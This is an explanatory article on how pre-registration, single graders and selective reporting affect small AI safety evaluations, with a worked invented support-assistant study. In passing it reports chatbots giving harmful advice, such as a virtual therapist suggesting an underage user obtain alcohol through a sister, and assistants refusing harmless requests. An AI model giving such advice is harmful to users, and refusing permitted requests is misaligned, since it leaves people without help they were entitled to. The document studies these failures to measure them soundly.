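# Pre-registration, single graders and honest reporting in small AI safety studies

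## What a small AI safety study is, and where it can mislead

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system does things it should not do, such as giving dangerous advice or revealing private information. Large laboratories and government institutes run evaluations with thousands of test questions, but a great many evaluations are small. In these, one to three people launch a chatbot, or change one that is already running, and want to know whether it behaves acceptably. They collect a few dozen of its replies, score each one against written criteria, and report how often something went wrong.

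An *evaluation dimension* is a property on which researchers judge the system, such as unsafe advice or disclosure of personal data. The *rubric* is the set of written rules for scoring a reply, for instance "unsafe if a user who followed this advice could come to harm". The *grader* applies the rubric and may be a person or a language model, the kind of AI system that produces the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model that grades is a *model grader*, often called an LLM judge.

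Small AI safety studies are small largely because their budgets are. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, made 77 quick grants worth a little over $50,000 in total. Most went to people running evaluations, training small models or repeating earlier safety research, typically for a few hundred dollars each. A grant of that size can pay for many chatbot replies but is unlikely to cover a panel of experts to read them.

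The best counts of how often one or two people do all the grading come from health care. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people graded language models' answers. At least 22 had only one or two graders, and the limitation the studies reported most often was the subjectivity of human judgement. An earlier review of 137 articles, *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, found that 64.5% relied on subjective means to define a successful answer.

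Bigger teams face the same shortage. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), fifteen physicians graded chatbot answers, but only one of them reviewed each question because the team lacked the capacity for more. In *PAIR-SAFE*, Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) recruited sixty mental health professionals to rate a system in which one language model checks and corrects another. For a closer reading, they relied on one clinician among the authors, who compared 48 replies before and after correction and judged 30 clearly better, 8 much the same and 10 worse.

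### Three small studies from 2026

*Intelligent virtual agents in psychotherapy* (Rolvien, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) is close to the typical case. Two licensed psychotherapists played people who raised suicide, alcohol or drugs, and each held twelve short spoken conversations with an animated virtual therapist that ran on an OpenAI model. Two other psychotherapists then watched recordings and scored the virtual therapist from 1 to 5 on things like recognising risk and pointing to sources of help. Each rater watched one tester's twelve conversations, so each conversation seems to have had one grader.

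The raters found critical replies in 7 of the 24 conversations (29%). In one, the virtual therapist suggested to a user who claimed to be underage that an 18-year-old sister could buy the alcohol. But the psychotherapists who had held the conversations gave the lowest possible score for risky information after every one. They used a different questionnaire and completed it right after each conversation, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. Still, a report based only on their answers would have included no harmful replies. Rolvien and colleagues call their findings preliminary, useful for generating hypotheses but not for confirming them.

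A study can also look larger than it is. After users complained that newer versions of ChatGPT had lost their empathy, Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran three OpenAI models five times each through 14 scripted scenarios of ten user messages. This produced 210 conversations and 2,100 replies, which a model grader scored from 1 to 10 on six dimensions. Keeman and Keeman detected no difference in empathy. Average scores for recognising a crisis rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o, the oldest of the three, to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, the newest, while scores for the safety of advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28.

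These results come from 14 scenarios. The most alarming result is from a scenario about a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, in which GPT-4o averaged only 3.6 out of 10 for recognising the crisis at the second and third messages. That average is based on five conversations with GPT-4o, all following one script. The model grader is a product of a company that the first author founded, and nobody had yet compared its scores with those of human experts. Keeman and Keeman disclose both facts and describe their sample as adequate for pilot-level tests.

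A study from outside AI safety research openly acknowledges the limits of relying on a single grader. Some survey researchers use language models to write imitation survey answers, then convert each answer into a rating from 1 to 5. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) tested a conversion method that compares an answer's wording with five sample sentences, one for each rating. To check the method, one researcher set the correct ratings for all 69 test answers. Vera Pichardo calls this the study's most significant limitation.

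The paper also roughly estimates the size of the problem. Before running any experiment on the models, Vera Pichardo marked about 14 of the 69 answers as cases where a reasonable second person might choose a neighbouring rating. The paper concludes from this that no method can meaningfully match the reference ratings more than about 87 to 90% of the time. A language model that rated the same answers directly matched 60 of the 69 (87%), so nobody can tell whether a remaining mismatch is the model's mistake or the researcher's.

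### Random error and bias

*Random error* makes some results too high and others too low, so it averages out as cases accumulate. *Bias* shifts results in the same direction each time, so adding more cases doesn't remove it.

Vera Pichardo measured a good example of each kind of error. A language model and the sentence-comparison method both rated 345 generated answers whose intended ratings were known. The language model's ratings were 0.23 points too low on average, and its errors had a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 0.46. The comparison method's ratings were only 0.08 points too high on average, but its errors spread twice as widely, with a standard deviation of 0.93. The language model is therefore the better choice for rating a single answer, but the comparison method is better for estimating the average of a thousand, because its errors in either direction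 largely cancel while the language model's average stays about a quarter of a point too low.

A *confidence interval* measures the size of random error. If researchers repeated the same study many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. For the 7 critical conversations out of 24, Rolvien and colleagues give an interval from 14.9% to 49.2%. Their data are therefore compatible with a virtual therapist that goes badly wrong in about one conversation in seven, and with one that does so in nearly half.

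The calculation assumes every grade is correct. If the raters were too strict, the whole interval is too high, and its width does not reflect that error.

### Three sources of misleading results

**Choosing what to report after seeing the data.** *Analytic flexibility* means all the choices that remain open once the results are visible. A team that measures five dimensions has five chances to find something to write about. It can also move the line between a safe and an unsafe reply, leave out conversations that seem odd, or compare subgroups. These choices can distort the findings even if nobody cheats, since each can look sensible on its own.

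*Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* shows the effect of one such choice. The study put thirty questions about recurrent mouth ulcers to five chatbots. Its reviewers judged 16 of the 150 answers potentially unsafe, and the chatbots did not differ detectably. The p-value was 0.565; this is the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if all five chatbots were equally safe, and researchers by convention look for a value below 0.05. While revising the paper, the authors repeated the test without five unsafe answers that they had classed as minor after the fact, and the p-value dropped to 0.078. This single decision about which answers to count moved the result from far above the conventional threshold to just above it. The authors reported both versions and labelled the second as a later analysis, but a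 less careful team could have published only the second.

Picking the best of many settings has a similar effect. Vera Pichardo tried more than a dozen configurations of the comparison method on a pilot set of 17 answers, and the best one matched 15 of them (88%). On the full set of 69, the same configuration matched 45 (65%). The paper attributes the drop to harder and more varied subject matter, which is surely part of it. But the match rate also fell, to 20 out of 26 (77%), in the three subject areas the pilot had covered. When a configuration is chosen because it scored best on 17 cases, that score is probably partly luck.

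*Pre-registration* addresses this source of error. Before the data exist, investigators make a time-stamped record of what they will measure and how they will score and analyse it. Analyses fixed in that record are *confirmatory*. Those chosen later are *exploratory*, and can suggest what to test next but cannot also serve as the test. Vera Pichardo stored such a plan in a version-control system on 9 February 2026, before generating the 345 answers, and then reported five confirmatory tests separately from the exploratory comparisons. The plan can also name a *primary dimension*, the one that will decide the main conclusion.

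**Errors by the grader.** Even experts with a written rubric disagree. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations with simulated adolescents, three clinicians independently judged each conversation after two training sessions. Their agreement was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, partly because they differed over when a given criterion applied at all. When only one person grades, the same uncertainty exists, but readers can't see it in the results.

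Some of a grader's errors are random, caused by tiredness or ambiguous replies. Systematic errors are more worrying. A strict grader inflates every rate. A grader who hopes that the new version of a system is safer may read its replies more generously, which distorts the comparison between versions and is a form of *observer bias*. A clearer rubric, *blinding* (hiding from the grader which version produced a reply) and a second grader who scores independently can reduce these errors. Using a language model as the grader keeps the investigator's hopes out of the scoring but introduces the model's own errors, such as the consistent underrating that Vera Pichardo measured.

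A small study can mislead because it has too few cases. With forty conversations, a single unsafe reply changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points. Some of that movement comes from the system itself. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) sent each of 401 test questions to ChatGPT three times under identical conditions. Depending on the condition, the three answers did not agree for up to 21% of the questions. Before collecting data, the researchers calculated that they would need at least 197 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a small difference in accuracy, roughly that between 50% and 60%. A typical small study collects only a fraction of that number.

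The cure is more cases. Where more are out of reach, a confidence interval at least shows readers how little the numbers pin down.

A strength in one of these areas does not make up for a weakness in another. If a team follows its registered plan exactly but uses a grader who favours the new version, the result is still biased. Agreement between two blinded graders on all forty conversations does not make the sample any larger. Size is perhaps the strength most easily mistaken for a remedy, because it narrows the interval. The 2,100 scores in Keeman and Keeman reduce random error within the study's 14 scenarios, but they cannot show whether the model grader scores as a clinician would.

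### An invented example: the support assistant

An organisation runs an AI assistant that answers its clients' questions. Before every conversation, the assistant's language model receives a text of standing instructions on how to behave. A staff investigator writes new instructions meant to make the assistant safer. To compare the two versions, the organisation randomly assigns incoming conversations to the old or the new instructions until it has 40 of each. Neither the investigator nor the clients choose the version, so the two groups of conversations differ at the outset only by chance.

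The study has five dimensions:

- unsafe advice, which is the primary dimension
- disclosure of personal data
- failure to refer to a human, when the client needs one
- unjustified refusal, in which the assistant declines a harmless request
- invented facts

The investigator who wrote the new instructions grades all 80 conversations, alone.

The investigator finds unsafe advice in 10 of 40 conversations (25%) under the old instructions and 4 of 40 (10%) under the new ones. The investigator finds no disclosure of personal data in the 40 conversations under the new instructions. The new instructions may have made the assistant safer. The investigator may also have graded the replies under the new instructions more leniently, or the old version may have had more of the difficult clients by chance.

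## What registering the dimensions before deployment buys, and what it does not

Readers have another reason to doubt the support assistant's results if the investigator has no dated record of choosing unsafe advice as the primary dimension. The investigator may have chosen it because the new instructions happened to look best on it.

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose the new instructions change nothing. A statistical test at the usual 5% level still finds a "significant" difference one time in twenty, through luck alone, so a single test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the five dimensions are independent of one another, the chance that all five tests correctly find nothing is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The chance of at least one false finding is what remains:

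1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

Random variation can make the new instructions look worse as well as better. Counting only false results in their favour, an investigator who runs five independent tests has about a 12% chance (1 − 0.975⁵) of at least one, compared with 2.5% for a single test.

The five dimensions are probably not independent. An assistant that gives unsafe advice probably should also have referred the client to a human. This overlap lowers the 23%, to as little as 5% if all five dimensions are perfectly correlated.

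Other choices raise the chance of a false finding further. The investigator could count borderline replies as safe or unsafe, and could keep or drop conversations that broke off early. That makes four possible analyses of each dimension and twenty in all. Twenty independent tests would give a 64% chance of a false finding. These twenty reuse the same 80 conversations, so if the dimensions are independent, the true chance is between 23% and 64%.

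The problem can arise even when an investigator runs only one of the twenty tests. An investigator may notice that the broken-off conversations look odd, drop them for a sensible reason and then run the test. With different data, the same investigator might have kept them. Because the choice depended on the data, the 5% error rate no longer holds. Statisticians call this the *garden of forking paths*. Deliberately trying analyses until one gives a p-value below 0.05 is called *p-hacking*, and it has much the same effect on the error rate.

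Picking out the largest of five differences afterwards also tends to exaggerate the size of the effect.

Pre-registration prevents the investigator from choosing the main result after seeing the data. Before the first conversation, the investigator records the primary dimension, unsafe advice, along with the rules for scoring borderline replies and the criteria for excluding conversations. One test then decides the main conclusion, with a 5% chance of a false finding if there is no real effect. The report still includes the other four dimensions, but none of them can replace unsafe advice as the main result.

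### Why language models make searching easier

Studies of language models involve many more than twenty choices. Researchers choose the model and its version, the wording of the prompt, the randomness setting and the rule for turning a reply into a score. *Large language model hacking* refers to the wrong conclusions researchers can reach when they use language models to label data. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) emphasises that well-meaning researchers face this risk too, because they must pick a configuration with little guidance on which is best.

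Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, demonstrated the range of results a researcher could get by varying an experiment's design. The experiment tested whether language models, like people, are prone to anchoring, which means pulling a numerical estimate towards a number they have just seen. Vaccaro varied it in ways that any researcher might, using nine models, three versions of the standing instructions, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions, and two rules for handling extreme answers. These choices combine to give 2,430 specifications.

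Each specification produced an anchoring index, where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from strongly negative, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could therefore report that language models anchor as people do, that they do not anchor at all, or that they do the reverse. The researcher could even report consistent anchoring in three models from different companies, which would look like a check on the result but could also have been selected.

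Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models really anchor. Part of the spread is surely real, since models and questions can differ in how much anchoring they produce, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how often researchers go wrong. It does show that someone who picks one specification after seeing the results can support almost any conclusion.

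Selective reporting is especially easy in experiments on how language models behave, because researchers choose the questions and scoring themselves and can run another version in seconds for pennies. A discarded version leaves no trace in the final report. Experiments with people also leave room for choice, but each extra version means more recruitment, payment and waiting. Standard AI benchmarks cost little to rerun, but their questions and scoring are already set.

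In 2023, the economist John Horton and co-authors argued that pre-registration makes sense where experiments are expensive, but that its benefit is hard to see when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost is exactly why researchers should register, because expense no longer limits how many versions they can try. Publishing the code doesn't solve this problem, because other people can rerun the final version and get the same numbers without learning how many versions came before it.

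A study of a live assistant is partly protected, because the investigator can't rerun 80 conversations with real clients. But if a model grader scores them, the investigator can rerun the grading as often as they like.

Small changes in grading can change a study's result. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, asked language models to judge whether each of 100 scientific peer reviews was written by a human or an AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so humans presumably wrote all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of them as AI-written when given one at a time, but 13 when given batches of ten. Someone who wanted evidence of AI-written reviews could have found it by changing the batch size.

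### Evidence from fields that already register studies

Medicine adopted registration early. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry, opened in 2000, and leading medical journals began requiring authors to register their trials in 2005. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large, US government-funded trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. They found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%), compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

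The drop is striking, but all the later trials in this sample were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have caused it. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some alternatives. For example, the share of trials that compared a treatment with a placebo hardly changed (60% before and 64% after). But reporting standards tightened in the same years, and approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, so the later trials may have tested weaker treatments. Ten of the 25 later trials also came from only four grants.

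The timing of registration raises another doubt. According to the start dates that Kaplan and Irvin list, 18 of the 25 registered trials received their first funding before the registry opened, so most of them probably registered partway through.

Another result from the same study is better evidence of how registration works. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found significant benefits on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported those 12 trials as successes.

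Psychology has gone further with *registered reports*. Authors submit their question, methods and analysis plan to a journal before they collect data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

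The 96% is too high to be credible. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Uptake of Preregistration* that researchers commonly plan studies to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect. About one study in five would then miss the effect even if every hypothesis were correct, so something must be filtering or reshaping the results in ordinary papers.

It is less clear that registration explains the 44%. A registered report combines a plan with early review and a promise of publication. The promise alone could increase the number of published negative results, because journals can no longer reject them. It may also attract authors with riskier hypotheses, who would otherwise fear having nothing to publish.

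Registration without that promise seems much less effective. A 2023 comparison matched 193 registered psychology studies with 193 unregistered ones on related topics from the same year, leaving out registered reports. On average, the registered studies found support for 69% of their hypotheses and the unregistered ones for 68%. Effects were somewhat smaller in the registered studies, but chance could explain the difference. The comparison found no robust evidence that pre-registration prevents p-hacking, although Vaccaro cites it among studies that show more negative results after registration.

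The registered studies had larger samples than the unregistered ones, with a median of 216 participants against 116. More of them also included a calculation of how many participants they needed (55% against 23%). Writing a plan may prompt researchers to think about sample size, which would benefit small safety studies.

#### Registration with and without a detailed plan

Evidence from economics may help explain why registration alone may achieve so little. A basic registration in that field can do little more than announce a trial, while a *pre-analysis plan* sets out the hypotheses and how the researchers will test them. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022) collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. They compared how many results fell just on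 either side of the significance threshold, because results tend to pile up just past it when researchers hunt for significance.

Registration alone made no meaningful difference. Among registered trials, however, the share of narrowly significant results was about 10 percentage points lower for those with an analysis plan. Publication bias also seemed smaller for these trials. Brodeur and colleagues estimated that a significant result was 1.38 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one when the trial had a plan, and 2.09 times as likely when it did not.

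Their definitions were loose. A trial counted as registered if its authors registered it at any time before it ended. Only 29 articles reported trials registered before the start, and even those showed a bump near the threshold. A plan counted as complete if the authors had attached any document of that kind, so we can't tell from the study how much detail is enough. In the journal version, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) conclude that registrations often contain too little detail to limit what researchers do once they have the data.

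Bennett and colleagues found a similar problem in sports science when they checked 2,006 articles from 2024. Results fully supported the hypothesis in 61 of 134 registered studies (46%) and 608 of 1,072 unregistered ones (57%), a difference they call negligible in size. But 93 of the 134 registered studies either had no hypothesis in the registration or reported a different one in the article, so most of the registrations did not commit researchers to the hypothesis they later reported.

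The gap was somewhat larger in research that links brain measurements to psychological traits. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* found at least one significant result in 21 of 26 registered studies (81%) and 475 of 489 unregistered ones (97%). The 81% is uncertain because it comes from only 26 studies.

No one randomly assigned researchers to register or not in any of these comparisons, so people who register may be more careful to begin with or work on different questions. The share of positive results is also an imperfect measure. A lower share could mean fewer false findings or worse hypotheses, and an equal share could hide an improvement, because larger studies detect more real effects.

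The case for registration therefore rests more on the arithmetic than on these comparisons. A plan that removes the choices also removes the false findings that depend on them. But evidence from economics and sports science suggests that many registrations leave the choices in place.

### Objections and replies

#### It hampers discovery

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the debate in natural language processing (NLP), the field of computing that deals with human language, as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. Socart, the critic, cites researchers who found that knowledge in a multilingual language model transferred best between languages with similar structures. They could hardly have known in advance which similarities would matter.

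Zeny, who defends registration, answers that exploratory work of this kind needn't be registered, as long as its authors label it correctly. Socart then worries that if registered studies seem more trustworthy and are easier to publish, supervisors will steer students towards safe, predictable questions. Zeny would welcome that shift, but researchers who rarely look for surprises will miss some important ones.

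As a compromise, Søgaard and colleagues would require registration only for confirmatory research where society can tolerate little error, such as work on legal and medical decision support. A study used to decide whether an assistant is safe enough for its clients seems to belong in the same group.

An investigator who finds, while grading, that the support assistant encouraged a client to stop taking medication does not need a registered hypothesis to report the reply or act on it, because showing that the reply occurred requires no statistical test. Registration matters when the investigator claims that such replies are rare or have become rarer.

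#### Researchers can register after looking

Søgaard and colleagues imagine Hippocrates with ten brain-injured soldiers and two hypotheses, that the heart is the seat of compassion and that the brain is the seat of rational thought. He examines the soldiers, sees that only the brain hypothesis looks promising, and registers that one. His registration looks like a prediction, even though he wrote it after seeing the results.

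Researchers can run a language model at any time, so they can easily see results before registering a study. Vaccaro proposes that they disclose their pilot work in the registration, including how many prompts and models they tried. A dishonest researcher can still lie, but would have to do so in a dated record that others may later check against the raw outputs.

As a stronger safeguard, Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers finalise their method on current models, register it, and then run the decisive analysis on the first suitable model released afterwards. Researchers can't tune their method to a model that doesn't exist yet. Those registering between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited an average of about two weeks for the next release.

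To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations on 20 models and two tasks where any positive finding had to be false. One task was to classify peer reviews. The other was to judge which of two consecutive days in a person's food diary had fewer calories, which should be the second day about half the time. A configuration that produced a false finding on one model failed to do so on the next model in 17 of 23 cases (74%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) for the diaries. In the part of the study that Thomas and colleagues had registered, the false finding disappeared in 6 of 7 cases.

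The diary results also show that registering in advance removes the benefit of searching for a favorable configuration, but not the ordinary rate of false findings. Of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration, 44 (24%) produced a false finding. On the next model, 12 of those 44 configurations (27%) produced one again, so choosing a configuration because it had "worked" before gave almost no advantage over choosing one at random. The ordinary rate was high because a result counted as a false finding if only 53% of answers were for the second day, while a conventional significance test on 100 diary pairs would have required 59%.

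An organisation with a live assistant can register its dimensions without waiting for a new model. Nobody has seen its future conversations with clients, so they can serve as the data if it registers before they begin.

#### Vague plans constrain nothing

Evidence from economics and sports science supports this objection. The obvious reply is to write more detailed plans, and Vaccaro supplies a template for experiments with AI agents. But in the dialogue, Socart fears that registration forms will grow until they burden honest researchers while doing little to stop dishonest ones.

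Supporters of pre-registration argue that it helps readers judge a test's *severity*, which is how likely the test was to expose the claim if it were false. In *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, Rubin (2024) argues that this benefit disappears once researchers are allowed to deviate from their plan.

Vaccaro accepts deviations if researchers disclose and justify them. The disagreement is about whether readers can still judge a test after its rules have changed. When researchers disclose a change, readers can at least see which choice was made late and ask whether the result depends on it, which they can't do for a study with no plan.

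#### Going on record can increase bias

Socart also argues that people who publicly predict a result will feel pressure to defend it. A good plan can reduce that pressure by committing the investigator to a question and a method but not to a forecast. The support assistant's investigator already hopes that the new instructions will work, so registration would add little to that bias.

#### A bad measure registered in advance is still bad

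This objection has no complete answer. If the researchers who studied the virtual therapist had registered only the testers' questionnaire, which recorded no risky information, they could have followed their plan perfectly and reported a reassuring result.

A registered analysis is also only one of many reasonable analyses, and its result is weak evidence of what the others would have shown. In *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, Bell and Kampman (2021) recommend running all the reasonable analyses and reporting every result, which is called a *multiverse analysis*. Vaccaro adds that researchers can register the whole set in advance, together with a rule for combining the results. A small team could do a modest version by registering two ways of treating borderline replies and promising to report both.

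### What a loose registration tells a reader

AI researchers mostly pre-register by choice. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that the field's conferences and journals did not require it, so a missing registration is not a sign of bad faith. The label "pre-registered" doesn't prove that a test was strict either, and readers have to open the registration to see which choices the researchers fixed in advance.

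Suppose the organisation had registered only this sentence: "We will assess the safety of the new instructions in 80 conversations." A reader could infer that the study was planned by that date and that the investigator did not stop at a convenient moment. Readers could also tell if the study was never reported. But the entry would give them no reason to believe that unsafe advice was always the primary dimension, so they should treat the fall from 10 cases to 4 as an exploratory finding, perhaps the best of five or more results.

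A registration that listed all five dimensions without naming a primary one would be more useful, because the reader could check that the report covers all five. The chance of at least one false finding would still be 23%, but the reader could reduce it to about 5% by requiring a p-value below 0.01 before accepting a result on any dimension, assuming the five tests are independent.

A plan can also be loose in only some parts. If the registration names unsafe advice as the primary dimension without defining it, the investigator can't switch to another dimension but can still change which replies qualify as unsafe. Readers can then trust the choice of dimension more than the counts of unsafe replies.

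### What early registration adds for a deployed system

The builder of a deployed system usually wants it to succeed and can often find something it does well. If the new instructions had reduced unjustified refusals but left unsafe advice unchanged, the organisation could truthfully announce that its assistant had become more helpful, without mentioning that the instructions were meant to make it safer. Bell and Kampman argue that clear hypotheses matter most for systems in real use, because such hypotheses "can prevent moving goalposts".

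Registering several dimensions together also guards against a misleading success. An assistant that refuses most questions will give very little unsafe advice. If the builder has committed to reporting unjustified refusals as well, readers will see that the assistant also became less helpful.

A plan written after launch but before grading would still limit some of the investigator's choices. By then, though, staff will have read conversations, heard complaints and learned where the assistant does well, and that knowledge can shape which dimensions they choose and where they draw the lines. Before deployment, they may have tried the assistant themselves, but they can't know how it will perform with real clients.

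Registering the five dimensions before deployment prevents the builder from deciding, once the results are in, that the assistant was meant to be good at something else. If unsafe advice has not fallen, the report has to open with that, even if clients like the new version better. The builder can still improve the assistant on those dimensions before launch, which is desirable if they reflect real risks to clients.

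## Writing the registration: dimensions, scoring rules and thresholds

Before launch, the support assistant's investigator has to write down the plan. A good draft would let a stranger take the same 80 conversations, follow the document and reach the same conclusion without asking any questions. Wherever the stranger would have to guess, the investigator could still decide that point after seeing the results.

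The registration can be short, as long as the investigator fills it in precisely. Thomas and colleagues adapted the form from AsPredicted, a website where researchers file study plans, for use with language models, and their version has only eight fields.

### What to write in each field

The document should open with the study's purpose and the decision that depends on it. Here, the organisation wants to know whether the new instructions make the assistant safer, so it can decide whether to use them for every client. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026), a step-by-step protocol for evaluating AI systems, separates this purpose from technical objectives such as the choice of metric. It points out that many evaluators start with what to measure and never clearly state why. Naming the decision also helps with the later fields. For example, if the organisation would withdraw the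 new instructions after a rise in unsafe advice, the plan needs a rule for recognising a rise as well as a fall.

The investigator next describes the system in enough detail for someone else to rebuild it. This includes the exact version of the language model (not just the product name), the settings that control how much its replies vary, any documents or tools it can consult, and the full text of both sets of instructions. Vaccaro also asks for the dates of access, because a company can change how a model behaves without renaming it.

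Each of the five dimensions then needs a definition, a scoring rule and a few borderline examples with their correct scores. The trained clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* disagreed partly over when a criterion applied, and borderline examples take little effort to write and can settle such questions early. The investigator should invent the examples, since real conversations may contain personal data.

The dimensions also need boundaries between them. Suppose a client mentions chest pain, and the assistant neither gives advice nor suggests calling anyone. This could reasonably count as unsafe advice or as failure to refer to a human, so an investigator who decides after seeing the results could move such cases into or out of the primary dimension.

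The investigator marks unsafe advice as primary and the other four dimensions as secondary. This is how a vague entry for the primary dimension compares with a usable one:

| Part of the entry | Vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | We will assess safety. | A conversation is unsafe if, in at least one reply, the assistant recommends or approves an action that could injure the client or someone else. |
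| Borderline cases | We will judge unclear cases individually. | Harmful advice followed by "but ask your doctor" is unsafe. Failing to mention a danger, without giving advice, counts under failure to refer. If the grader can't decide, the conversation is unsafe. |
| Sample | We will review recent conversations. | The first 40 eligible conversations under each version after launch, with versions assigned at random. |
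| Comparison | We will compare the two versions. | The percentage of unsafe conversations under the old instructions minus the percentage under the new ones, with a 95% confidence interval. |
| Conclusion | We will report whether safety improved. | We will claim a reduction only if the whole interval is above zero. |

In the usable entry, the unit counted is the conversation, not the reply. If the investigator could switch between the two, a conversation with five unsafe replies could count once or five times.

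The sampling rule needs an end point. Collection stops at 40 conversations per version, whatever the grades are. If the investigator graded conversations as they arrived and could stop at any time, a lucky run would be enough to produce a good result. The number should come from a calculation of what the study could detect. Vaccaro allows designs that change partway through, provided the researchers register the rule for changing them. For example, they might commit to harder questions if a model gets more than 90% right in a pilot. If the study involves real clients, the organisation should also reserve the right to withdraw a dangerous version at once.

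In the next field, the investigator writes that one person, who also wrote the new instructions, will grade all 80 conversations, and states whether that person will see which version produced each conversation. Carro and colleagues suggest leaving details about team members out of the filed plan where they are sensitive or irrelevant. The plan can omit the investigator's name, but readers need to know that the grader wrote the instructions under test. For a model grader, Vaccaro requires the model version, the full grading prompt and a procedure for cases where the grader refuses to give a score.

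It will be hard to decide whether some conversations should count. For example, a client may leave after one message, or a staff member may be testing the system. The investigator could exclude only staff tests and conversations in which the assistant never replied, and replace each excluded conversation with the next one under the same version.

Refusals need their own scoring rule. A refusal contains no advice, so it counts as safe on the primary dimension, and if the request was harmless it also counts as an unjustified refusal. If the assistant refused in 5 of 40 conversations and gave unsafe advice in 4 others, excluding the refusals would raise the unsafe rate from 10% (4 of 40) to 11.4% (4 of 35).

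In the analysis field, the investigator names the formula for the confidence interval, because with only 40 conversations per version, different formulas can give different answers. The investigator also commits to reporting the counts for the four secondary dimensions, whatever they turn out to be.

#### Thresholds and the wording of a null result

A threshold connects each possible result to a conclusion. The plan needs an *equivalence margin*, which is the largest difference that the organisation would still consider unimportant, written as a number. The investigator can then apply these rules in order:

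1. If the whole confidence interval lies within the margin, the study found no important difference.
2. If not, but the whole interval is above zero, the new instructions reduced unsafe advice.
3. If the whole interval is below zero, they increased it.
4. In every other case, the result is inconclusive.

Other dimensions may need a different kind of threshold. For example, the organisation might decide to investigate after a single disclosure of personal data, regardless of how the two versions compare.

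The plan should also give a reason for each threshold. Carro and colleagues illustrate this by rewriting an earlier study to fit their protocol. In that study, researchers looked for prompts that made GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, produce false statements. The target was a false-statement rate above 70%, because about 30% of GPT-3's statements on well-known facts were false anyway, and a rate well above half would be enough to show that the model was vulnerable.

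Finally, the investigator writes the report's opening sentence in case the study finds no clear effect. For an inconclusive result, it could be "We could not tell whether the new instructions changed how often the assistant gives unsafe advice." A result within the margin needs a different sentence, because it is evidence that any difference is small. If the organisation's managers would be unwilling to publish either sentence, it's better to find out before launch.

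### Templates for the whole plan

A small team doesn't have to design the document from scratch. PREP-Eval divides an evaluation into six phases:

1. goals and objectives
2. evaluation design
3. project plan
4. data collection
5. data analysis
6. conclusions and review

At step 3.2, the team registers the study by filing its work from the first three phases in a time-stamped repository. At step 6.4, the team completes the registration by adding the final report and explaining every deviation from the plan. Carro and colleagues call these two steps the desirable minimum. The filing can be public or private, and a team can share a private plan with a review board or a secure third party.

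They based the structure on CRISP-DM, a protocol for data-mining projects from the late 1990s. Anyone who evaluates AI can use their protocol, but they consider it especially useful for small and medium-sized teams that build on existing models and may lack an established way to evaluate them. The support assistant's organisation fits this description. The checklists include practical matters that a first-time investigator could easily miss, such as securing access to the system and planning for findings that are hard to interpret.

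The protocol doesn't cover in detail how to use results to decide whether to deploy a system, so the organisation has to write that part itself. It also allows late changes. Pilot tests come after registration, in phase 4, and in phase 5 the team may revise its analysis or exclusion rules after a first look at the data. Carro and colleagues require the team to document these changes, but a team that writes an exclusion rule after seeing the data can still choose a convenient one.

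They advise against using the protocol when timelines are very short, for purely exploratory work, or for routine evaluations whose methods are already settled. Their published examples are five existing studies and one hypothetical case. These show that the protocol can describe many kinds of evaluation, but they don't yet show that teams who follow it get more reliable results.

#### Exact prompts and the history of piloting

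Vaccaro's template is for experiments on how AI agents behave, and it requires more detail about the model and its prompts. Even small changes in wording or formatting can change what a model does, so researchers must include every prompt word for word, along with the standing instructions and any worked examples the model receives.

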